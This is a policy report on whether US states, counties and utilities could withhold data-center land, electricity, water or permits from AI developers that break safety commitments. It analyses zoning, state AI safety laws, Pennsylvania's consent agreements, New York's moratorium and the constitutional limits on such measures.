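# Subnational denial of compute, land, power and water to AI developers

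## What a data center needs and which governments control it

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on data centers, buildings full of computers that occupy large tracts of land and can draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, state and local governments grant most of the permissions a data center needs. A county or city zones the land, a state agency issues environmental permits, and utilities under state or local regulation supply the electricity and usually the water. Each of these bodies can refuse, within limits. In this report, "denial" means a government's refusal, suspension or withdrawal of a resource or permission that a data center needs.

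Local governments already turn data centers away over scarce water, noise or the fear of higher electricity bills. It is much less settled whether they could also do so to punish an AI developer for breaking agreed terms. Agreed terms are commitments the developer has accepted in a contract, a permit condition, a utility tariff (the approved rates and rules on which a utility serves its customers) or a published safety framework (its plan for testing for and handling severe risks from its models). As of early December 2026, no American state, county or utility appears to have a rule that withholds land, power or water because a developer broke a commitment on AI safety. State legislators have focused on other issues. The law firm WilmerHale, in *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), counted more than 200 state bills on data centers in 2025, over 40 of which became law. Their subjects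 include energy prices, water use, siting and labor standards.

### What a large campus uses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines one as one or more buildings near each other that share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. A data center's size is usually given as its maximum electricity draw in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest operating campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

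These estimates count only the computing hardware, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overhead add roughly 20 to 40% at peak under Epoch AI's default assumptions, which would bring New Carlisle to over 1,200 MW. A law that applies "above 50 MW" therefore has to specify whether that includes overhead. Announced capacity can be much higher than the estimates, with or without overhead. The Washington Examiner reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) that Meta's Hyperion campus will be a 5,000 MW facility, while Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of computing hardware there by 2028.

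The New Carlisle site covers 1,200 acres, according to TelcoNews. Meta's Hyperion began with 2,250 acres of rural Louisiana, and Fortune (2026) found that the company had quietly bought 1,400 more.

Water use varies so much from site to site that a single typical figure would mislead. In many places, the cheapest way to remove the heat from computers is to evaporate water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a large data center cooled this way can often need more than 1 million gallons on a hot summer day, and that some planned facilities may need as much as 8 million. Operators can instead circulate the same water in a closed loop or cool with outside air. Oracle (2025) forecasts in a fact sheet that each of the eight buildings on the campus it is equipping for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will use about 12,625 gallons a year to maintain the cooling system. The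 total for all eight would be about 101,000 gallons a year, roughly as much as one American household uses.

New Carlisle falls somewhere in between. Amazon Web Services, which runs the data center there, reports in its *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) that it withdrew about 24.2 million gallons of water across Indiana in 2025, or about 66,000 a day on average. It also reports that its data centers in New Carlisle's county need no cooling water from October to March. But annual totals understate the capacity a data center requires, because a water system has to meet demand on its peak day. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak day often reaches six times its average day and sometimes more than ten.

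Cooling a data center without water takes more electricity. Han and colleagues cite a large company's estimate that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campuses cuts power demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling. If a town refuses to supply water, the developer may therefore redesign the building and ask the electric utility for more power.

### Developer, builder, host and utility

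Here, "developer" means a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The trade press usually uses "data center developer" for a construction or property company, which we call the builder. The builder finds the site and puts up the buildings. The host, often a cloud company, owns the computers and rents them out, and the utility delivers power or water. One firm can fill several of these roles, but at the largest sites different firms often fill them.

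A data center's builder, hardware owner, power supplier and user can all be different companies. In Saline Township, Michigan, Related Digital is building the campus, Oracle will own the hardware, DTE Energy will supply all the electricity, and OpenAI will use the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At Abilene, two companies share the builder's role. Lancium finds the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe constructs the buildings, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists Amazon as the owner of the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic as their user.

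This division of labor makes it harder to use denial to hold a developer to its safety commitments, because the zoning approval and the electricity account may well belong to another company. A denial can then fall first on a company that made no commitment. It can also miss the developer, because computing capacity changes hands. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) reports that an expansion at Abilene that its backers first planned for OpenAI and Oracle went to Microsoft instead. Several users can also share one building, so switching it off would penalize all of them.

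### Who controls land, power and water

Counties and cities do most zoning, which sets the rules on what an owner may build where. They have no independent standing under the federal Constitution; their state creates them and can expand, limit or remove their powers. Some state constitutions guarantee cities a degree of self-government, called "home rule", but the strength of that guarantee varies a good deal. When a state overrides its localities, this is called state preemption. West Virginia has gone furthest with it. *States offer big incentives for data centers* (Levy, 2025) reports on a law there that creates special districts free from local zoning and electric rate regulation. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, describes another that forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way". State law would therefore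 stop a West Virginia county from refusing a data center over a broken safety promise, before any question of federal law arose.

States issue most environmental permits. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), explains that state and local agencies typically issue the permits for power equipment on a data center's own site. Some of those agencies act under authority that the federal government has delegated to them through laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. These agencies apply standards written for air or water quality, which give them no obvious grounds to deny a permit because a developer broke a promise about AI training.

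Electricity regulation is split between retail and wholesale. According to Lawson and colleagues, states in the early 1900s gave each electric utility a monopoly over a territory, and in return the utility had to submit its rates to a regulator and serve everyone in that territory. A state commission regulates investor-owned utilities. A city-owned utility usually answers to the city, and a cooperative to a board that its customers elect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power between states. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid does not exchange electricity with its neighbors.

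Data centers long counted as ordinary retail customers, which put them under state jurisdiction. In June 2026, however, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for new customers that draw 50 MW or more and connect at high voltage. According to Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, the commission claims exclusive authority over the transmission service that reaches such customers, the studies that precede it, and the grid upgrades it makes necessary. States keep authority over the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell at retail, and the siting and construction of the project itself. A state that wants to withhold power therefore has a stronger legal position when it regulates the retail sale than when it interferes with transmission.

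A data center can get power without buying it from the local utility, either by contracting with a particular power plant and taking delivery over the grid or by building its own plant and bypassing the grid. Lawson and colleagues report an industry analysis in which developers intended to power a quarter of planned data center capacity from their own plants, though only about 2% of that announced supply was running by mid-2026.

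Control of water is even more local. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that public water systems supply 97% of the water that American data centers use on site. The city or water authority that runs the system holds the water rights and decides, within state law, whether it can take on a new customer. A data center that wants its own well or river intake must hold water rights itself and comply with state law on withdrawals. Few have tried this, but one proposed for Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Hyperion is located, would use groundwater for cooling. Congress has mostly stayed out of the matter, and the Water Supply Act of 1958 recognizes that states and local interests have primary responsibility for developing water supplies.

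In Georgia, for example, *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centers typically buy water from municipal systems, while the state's Environmental Protection Division handles allocation and permits. Power comes from Georgia Power, whose rates the state's Public Service Commission reviews, or from one of the cooperatives. Counting the county's zoning board, a builder outside Atlanta deals with four or five separate bodies, each of which may refuse only on grounds allowed by the law governing it.

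Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law, which is known as federal preemption. Congress can act only within its listed powers, and the most useful one here is the power to regulate interstate commerce. According to a summary by the news service Legis1, a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report concluded that Congress could use that power to regulate the siting, construction and operation of data centers directly, though no court has yet ruled on the point. Congress could also override state and local restrictions, but it could not order state officials to carry out a federal program, a limit known as the anti-commandeering rule. Some bills pending in September 2026 sought a national halt on construction, while others sought clearer federal authority over grid connections. Even where Congress has not legislated,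 the Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate trade or interfere with the federal government.

### Five premises and three cases

For a government to use denial effectively against a developer that has broken agreed terms, five things have to be true at once:

1. The government controls something the developer needs.
2. State law lets it withhold that thing for this reason.
3. Federal law does not forbid it.
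4. The developer cannot cheaply get the same thing elsewhere.
5. There are clear terms, and the government can prove that the developer broke them.

The second premise depends largely on the words "for this reason". Even if a utility may disconnect a customer for not paying, it may not be allowed to disconnect one whose tenant skipped a safety test. The fourth premise concerns whether a denial would affect the developer, not whether it is lawful. On-site power plants and closed cooling loops weaken the government's position here, while the time and money already spent on a campus strengthen it. Whether data centers make good leverage even when all five premises hold is a separate dispute.

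Three invented cases put the premises to work.

In Case A, a county pauses approval of all data centers above 50 MW for one year while it studies the local supply of water and power. This is a moratorium, a temporary halt on a whole class of projects. New York imposed one statewide in July 2026, when it suspended environmental permits for up to a year. No developer has promised anything, so the fifth premise does not apply. The county needs only the authority to pause approvals and a genuine planning reason to do so.

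**Case B.** A state grants a site permit on condition that the developer using the data center follows its own published safety framework, and the state may revoke the permit if it proves a breach. The developer wrote the agreed terms, but someone still has to establish what they require and what the developer did inside its laboratories. If a builder or host holds the permit, the state also needs a way to bind the developer as a tenant.

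**Case C.** A state forbids every utility in its territory to serve one named developer because the developer promised to pause training a model and then continued. The utilities were not party to the promise and may have a legal duty to serve. Their direct customer may be a cloud company with other users in the same buildings. The state has also singled out one firm, probably headquartered in another state, for conduct that may have taken place in a data center in neither state.

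## Agreed terms: what developers promise and what follows a breach

A developer that breaks a promise to test its models faces very different consequences from a builder that breaks a promise to recycle cooling water. In California and New York, the penalty for a developer that breaks its safety promises is a fine. Governments that can revoke a permit or take back a tax break have so far used that power to enforce promises about electricity, water, noise and jobs.

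| Promise | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy | Can a breach cost the site its permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | As a rule, nobody | Bad publicity | No |
| Published safety framework (California, New York) | State attorney general | Fine | No |
| Community benefits agreement | Whoever signed it | Damages or a court order | Only if the permit refers to it |
| Tax abatement with a repayment clause | The body that granted it | Repayment | No |
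| Conditional use permit | City or county | Fine or revocation | Yes |
| Development agreement | Either party | Termination, damages or a court order | It can cost the builder its guaranteed zoning |
| Pennsylvania consent agreement | State environmental agency | Daily penalties | Possibly |

### Safety promises and fines

Seven of the largest AI companies have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) notes that the pledge is non-binding. An attorney general might sue a company for deceiving the public with a pledge, but normally nobody can sue just to make the company keep it.

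Safety frameworks were also voluntary until September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The act gives no agency the power to withdraw a permit, electricity or water.

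New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million. Here too, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework.

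One part of the RAISE Act looks a little like a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no express power to cancel it over a safety breach. A developer that operates without one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, against revenue of more than $500 million.

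Both acts leave other legal remedies in place, so either state could pass a separate law that adds the loss of a permit. California's cities and counties are much more constrained, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California county therefore could not enact Case B as an ordinance. It is less clear whether it could negotiate the same term in a contract, because the act refers to ordinances, regulations and "other law".

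Developers write these promises themselves, which is a bigger weakness. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum level of strictness. A developer may also change its framework, so it can weaken a commitment it expects to miss, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Deals that bind the site

Local deals usually bind the builder. In a community benefits agreement, the builder promises money, jobs or quieter equipment to residents or a local government in return for their support. These agreements are contracts, so anyone who signed one can sue over a breach. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a set of proposals for stopping or restricting data centers, ranks them below legislation because each covers a single project and a few residents may bargain away what others wanted. The toolkit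 suggests making compliance with the agreement a condition of the building's permit.

Saline Township in Michigan got its terms by settling a lawsuit. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* reports that the township board voted four to one in September 2025 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland, and that the builder immediately sued. Under the settlement, the project may use only 250 acres. The builder must also set up a fund to restore the land if the data center closes, and the community receives $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other local investment. None of the reported terms concerns what OpenAI, the campus's future user, does with the computers.

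Tax breaks often come with a repayment clause, or clawback, but the clause does little if nobody checks whether the company met its obligations. In Heatmap's *A conversation with Nevada attorney general Aaron Ford*, Ford accused the governor of granting $200 million in abatements without checking whether the recipients had met their local hiring and environmental obligations. Ford was running against the governor at the time, so this is a campaign claim, not an audit finding. The National Law Review's *States Reconsider Data Center Incentives and Permitting* (2026) reports that Illinois and Ohio paused new tax breaks in 2026. It warns builders that states may honor an existing agreement and still impose new terms on later phases of the same campus.

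A conditional use permit gives a local government more direct control over the site. In many places, a data center that meets the zoning rules is approved automatically, or "by right", and officials can't attach conditions. They can if the zoning code requires a conditional use permit. The AI Now Institute's model conditions include approved plans for water, energy and noise, regular public reporting and binding commitments on jobs. If a developer breaches them, the institute wants the local government to be able to revoke either the permit or the certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use the building. It cautions that cities may need legal advice on revoking occupancy and may have to amend their codes to raise fines. It cites the data center ordinance in Benton County, Arkansas, where the fine for a violation is $1,000, as an example of a weak rule.

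The institute addresses harm from AI itself mostly through separate laws. In its toolkit, it recommends that local governments restrict automated decisions by their own agencies, ban biometric surveillance and rent-fixing software, and reserve the right to void contracts with AI vendors that break accountability terms. None of these measures covers model training. In its zoning guidance, the institute recommends passing data center ordinances "hand in hand" with rules on AI.

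A development agreement is a contract in which a local government fixes the zoning rules for a project for some years and the builder provides public benefits in return. California's statute on these agreements requires the builder to show at least once a year that it has complied in good faith. If the local government finds on substantial evidence that the builder has not complied, it may change or end the agreement. Utilities also have contracts for very large customers, called large-load tariffs, but these mainly secure payment.

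### Pennsylvania's consent rule

Pennsylvania has built the most elaborate system for turning promises into permit conditions. Its executive order, which Governor Josh Shapiro signed on August 18, 2026, covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. The state's Department of Environmental Protection may issue permits for a project only after it has every local zoning approval it needs. If the builder signs a consent agreement with the department, its applications are reviewed as they come in. If it refuses, the department will not start reviewing until the builder has its local approvals and any water authorizations, and will issue no permits until it has reviewed every application. The governor's press release, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), opens with the stricter claim that the department reviews only projects that have signed,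 but the order also lets unsigned projects take the slower route.

The agreement's 33-page template, as summarized in Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), requires enough new power supply to cover the site's full peak demand, payment for grid upgrades, at least 50 permanent jobs and three public air-quality monitors. No listed term concerns AI safety. The builder waives any right to challenge the agreement's content. If a data center fails to comply, the tax authorities may reclaim its sales-tax exemption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026) adds that the permit could be revoked after a breach.

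Law firms disagree about the daily penalties. Morgan Lewis reports $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaches of the core energy terms. Bockis, Dixon and Witmer's *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key* gives the same daily amounts but doesn't mention megawatts. On Morgan Lewis' reading, a 1,000 MW campus that failed to secure its promised power would owe $25 million to $100 million a day. By comparison, a developer that ignored its own safety framework would owe California at most $1 million per violation.

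The template leaves these figures open to negotiation, and PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* notes that each builder may end up with different terms. The system also rests on an executive order, which a later governor could rescind. Bockis and colleagues question whether part of the order is legal, because some permit programs set deadlines for the department to act and the order says it does not override existing law.

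### Case B as a draft clause

In Case B, a state permit requires the developer using a data center to follow its own safety framework. A clause to that effect might read:

1. The permit holder shall ensure that any large frontier developer using at least half of the site's computing capacity complies with the safety framework it has filed with the agency. A later version replaces the filed one only with the agency's written consent.
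2. If the agency believes that a developer has materially breached the framework, it shall notify the developer, the host and the permit holder in writing, citing the provision and the evidence.
3. The developer has 60 days to cure the breach, or 10 days if the breach poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
4. If the breach continues, a judge independent of the agency shall hold a hearing, at which the agency must prove the breach.
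5. After a finding of breach, the agency may impose daily penalties. If the breach still continues, it may refuse permits for expansion and then suspend the permit for the part of the site that the developer uses. It may revoke the whole permit only after a second finding.
6. Any party may appeal to a state court. The suspension does not begin until the appeal ends, unless the judge finds an imminent danger.
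7. The permit holder shall include these terms in every new lease or cloud contract with a large frontier developer. It owes no penalty if it ends the developer's use of the site within 90 days of a finding.

The trigger has to specify a fixed version of the framework, because both state acts let developers revise their frameworks. The 50% threshold comes from Pennsylvania, where data centers must report the parent company of whoever operates the site or uses at least half of its capacity. A developer could stay below that threshold by spreading its work over several sites, but a lower one would cover more tenants and lead to more disputes.

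Proving a breach would be harder than defining one. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A developer that promises only to consider outside testing can skip the testing without breaking its word. Tougher penalties could give developers a reason to promise even less. The agency could insist on precise commitments before accepting a filing, but it would then be writing safety rules itself and would need the authority and expertise to do so.

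An environmental agency is unlikely to have staff who can judge whether a developer has adequately tested a model for, say, its ability to help with biological weapons, but SB 53 could give it some evidence to start from. The law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years and to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, and it lets state officials pass those reports to other agencies. Alternatively, the clause could apply only after the attorney general has won a case under SB 53, with that judgment treated as proof. This would be more reliable, but the model might be out of use before the case ends.

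Some breaches are easy to cure, such as a missed report, which the developer can file late. If the developer trained a model without a promised test, it can still run the test, but the model already exists. The clause should say what counts as a cure in that case, such as the developer not using the model until it passes.

The lighter remedies come first because revocation would also harm the host and any other tenants. Refusing permits for expansion may be the most useful step because it doesn't affect existing customers and large campuses usually grow in phases. The right to appeal differs from Pennsylvania's waiver, which covers the content of the agreement. A builder might accept such a waiver for known energy terms but would be rash to accept one for the conduct of a tenant it cannot supervise.

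The last paragraph of the clause deals with that tenant. Pennsylvania's template is a partial model because the duties in its community benefit agreements can pass down to owners, operators and tenants. According to the executive order, most proposed data centers in the state have no identified end user. The state may therefore not know which developer it will need to bind when it issues the permit, so the duty has to attach to future leases. The duty is hard to apply to existing leases because a host cannot rewrite a signed contract on its own.

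### Whether the condition fits the site

An exaction is something a government demands in return for a land-use permit, such as a strip of land for a road. The Supreme Court limits exactions because an owner who badly needs a permit may agree to almost anything. In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court ruled that a condition must have an "essential nexus" to a harm that would have justified refusing the permit. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city wanted land for flood control and a bicycle path from a store owner who planned to expand, and the Court added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. *Koontz* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money and to permits that a government denies because the owner refused a demand. In *Sheetz* (2024), a county made a man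 pay $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court ruled that fees are not exempt from these limits just because a legislature set them.

Case B would probably fail the nexus test if a court applied it. A state can refuse a permit because a data center would drain an aquifer or foul the air, but a skipped safety test in a San Francisco laboratory has no bearing on either. A catastrophe caused by the model would harm the state's residents just as much if the developer had trained it in another state, so that danger does not come from this use of this land. The best local link is the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which someone could steal from the building. Both state acts already require frameworks to cover the protection of unreleased weights. A condition limited to guarding the weights on site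 would have a much better chance of passing the test.

Proportionality would be just as difficult, because the state would have to estimate how much of a model's risk comes from one campus when the developer may have trained it at several. There is no accepted method for doing this.

The state's best defense is that Case B does not involve an exaction. The four Supreme Court cases concerned demands for land or money, and a duty to follow a safety framework requires neither. In *Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the Court declined to apply *Dolan*'s proportionality test outside exactions, and in 2015 California's supreme court held that a city could require builders to sell some homes cheaply without meeting either test. This defense may well protect the bare duty to comply, but it would not protect a requirement to pay into a safety fund before opening, which is the kind of demand *Koontz* covers.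 Revoking the permit of a finished building could also lead to a takings claim.

State zoning law may be a more immediate obstacle for a county. New York's highest court held in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988) that zoning conditions must concern the use of the land and not the person who occupies it. Case B's condition concerns the occupant, so a county relying on ordinary zoning powers in a state with New York's rule could not impose it. A state legislature can authorize such a condition by statute.

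A freely negotiated agreement is harder to challenge. In *Leroy Land* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to let a builder challenge terms it had accepted in a settlement, reasoning that *Nollan* concerns conditions a government imposes. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that agreed to a safety term in return for fixed zoning or public land. How free the choice must be is debatable. Pennsylvania lets a builder refuse the consent agreement and still get its permits, but Bockis and colleagues note that local and environmental approvals can each take years, so handling them one after the other is costly. A builder could argue that this pressure effectively makes the agreement a permit condition.

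Subsidies give the state the most freedom, because nobody is entitled to a special tax break and a company that dislikes the terms can pay the ordinary tax. A sales-tax exemption with a repayment clause would be the safest place for a state to attach an AI safety term to a data center today. But in a 2013 case about federal grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court ruled that a government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded program. So a state could ask a developer to follow its framework, but not to stop criticizing AI regulation.

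### Case C and the singling out of one firm

In Case C, a state forbids all utilities from serving one named developer because the developer resumed training after promising to pause. The exactions cases hardly matter here, since nobody is applying for a permit. The main difficulty is that the state has singled out one company.

The Constitution forbids states from passing bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. If a legislature enacted Case C, the law would name its target and penalize past conduct without involving a court. The remaining issue is whether losing electricity counts as punishment. Courts consider whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it serves some other purpose, and whether the legislators meant to punish.

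Two federal appeals court decisions suggest when a law aimed at one company is a bill of attainder. After an accident shut the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant for much of 2000, New York barred its owner, Con Edison, from charging customers for the replacement power. One court struck that law down as a bill of attainder in 2002. In 2018, another upheld Congress's ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's software in federal systems, because the ban was meant to protect those systems from intrusion. Case C looks more like the Con Edison law, because the state is not protecting its own computers and its stated reason is a broken promise. A general rule covering any developer that breaks a binding pause, with a hearing before any penalty, would be much safer legally. A governor's order might avoid the attainder clause, which courts generally apply only to legislation, but the developer could still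 demand notice and a hearing under the Fourteenth Amendment.

Equal protection is a weaker argument for the developer. A single person or company can sue as a "class of one" if a government intentionally treats it differently from others in the same position with no rational basis. In the leading case, *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village asked a homeowner for a 33-foot strip of land before it would connect her to the public water supply, when it had asked others for 15 feet. The state in Case C can answer that this developer is different because it broke a promise. That answer fails if a rival broke a similar promise and kept its power. Builders are already making arguments of this kind. Heatmap reported that DC Blox sued Nashville in August 2026, calling the city's moratorium "a targeted attack" on the company.

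The third limit is the rule against retaliation for speech, and the closest recent comparison is the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which put the dispute before two courts, as Anthropic (2026) set out in a court filing.

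In March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked one Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. She blocked it permanently on August 27. MeriTalk reported that Lin found unlawful retaliation for speech and a violation of due process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means. The Pentagon had weakened its case by pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

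The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., left the other designation in place. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that disliked the model could just decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law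 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Washington ruling would give a state in Case C only limited support. The Pentagon worried about software in its own supply chain, while the state would be cutting off a company's electricity over work done for other customers. Lin's distinction between declining to buy and punishing also counts against the state. A state that only stopped buying the developer's products would have a stronger legal position, though the Supreme Court's *Gould* decision on barring lawbreakers from state contracts limits even that option.

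Working through the utilities would not help. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

The state would answer that resuming a training run is conduct, not speech. That argument should succeed if the record supports it. If the governor had spent the previous month attacking the developer for lobbying against an AI bill, the state would have to prove that it would have imposed the ban anyway. Its best evidence would be a standard written before the quarrel and already applied to another developer.

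## Land: zoning, permits and moratoria

Most land-use decisions apply to a piece of land or a class of buildings, so governments that make them rarely face the objection that they have singled out one company. For the same reason, these decisions are poorly suited to punishing one developer for breaking a promise.

A builder that wants to use farmland or residential land usually has to ask the council or county board to rezone it. Most states treat rezoning as legislation, so no applicant is entitled to it. Officials can vote no with a developer's record in mind, and a court will usually uphold the vote if there was a plausible land-use reason for it, such as traffic. This is the easiest local land power to use against a particular company, but it doesn't apply if the land is already zoned for the project.

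A special-use permit, also called a conditional use permit, gives officials less freedom. For each project, the zoning board has to hear evidence and apply the criteria in its code, which typically cover noise, traffic, water and the effect on neighbors. A board that refused a permit because an AI company had skipped a safety test would have no criterion to cite. It would have a better case if the company had broken noise limits at another site, since that bears on whether it will obey them at this one.

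State environmental permits also concern one project, but some environmental laws consider the applicant's record. Federal strip-mining law, for example, bars new permits for a company with uncorrected violations at other mines it owns or controls. This is a useful model for denying permits based on conduct, although in mining the old violations and the new permit involve the same kind of harm.

Moratoria and outright bans apply to a whole class. So does a pause on environmental permits of the kind New York ordered in 2026.

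### New York's order and the legislature's bill

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, creating the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. It covers sites that use, or can use, 50 MW or more. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand such a site, unless it had found the application complete before July 14. Discretionary permits require officials to exercise judgment. The department may still handle routine approvals, such as registrations and coverage under existing general permits for discharging water. Local governments can still issue their own permits.

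The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* notes that the order defines research broadly, so a developer might argue that a campus for training experimental models qualifies. Splitting a campus in two to stay under the threshold would be less promising, because the order counts buildings on adjoining sites together.

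Governor Hochul's office expects New York's data center moratorium to last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order sets no such limit. The moratorium ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final statewide study of data centers' environmental effects, along with its findings, so a late study would extend it.

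Governor Hochul said New York had 30 applications under consideration, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Requests to connect data centers to the state's grid totaled nearly 12,000 MW in May 2026. But the state has not attracted the very largest campuses, according to AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The order is therefore a limited test of what happens when a state turns away the biggest developers.

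The legislature had passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. It would pause state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more for one year. Unlike the order, it would also impose permanent rules, including requirements for public hearings, separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, payments to host communities and labor standards for construction. The act would also require data centers to use 90% renewable energy by 2040, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). Some of the rules would apply to sites as small as 5 MW.

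The order is harsher than the bill in one respect, because it has no exemption for construction already under way. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the bill exempts renewals of existing permits and projects that have started construction by the day it takes effect. A builder that had broken ground but still had an incomplete application for a discretionary permit would therefore have to wait under the order but could continue under the bill. BTPM reported that the bill exempts only public research, but DLA Piper found exemptions for manufacturing, education and medical care in both measures.

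Hochul did not sign the bill in July, although some coverage that month confused it with the order. 710 WOR's *NY Governor Hochul To Sign Data Centers Moratorium* (2026) said she was about to sign a bill. As of late November, she had neither signed nor vetoed it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide. Hodgson Russ expects a veto. Bill Conrad, an assemblyman who voted for the bill, told BTPM he expects negotiated amendments.

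Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's approach to the bill. Neither measure depends on how a developer tests or trains its models, so a company that has kept its safety promises has to wait as long as one that has broken them.

### Maine, local moratoria and the November votes

Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed LD 307, an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). According to AP, she did so because it would have blocked a data center planned for a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Measures that cover a whole class of projects often also block ones that officials want.

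More states may follow New York in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centers by executive order on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Legislators there are also discussing an 18-month moratorium, and a few want a complete ban. A Colorado state representative is drafting a bill to halt the largest projects until the state has rules to protect water supplies and electricity customers.

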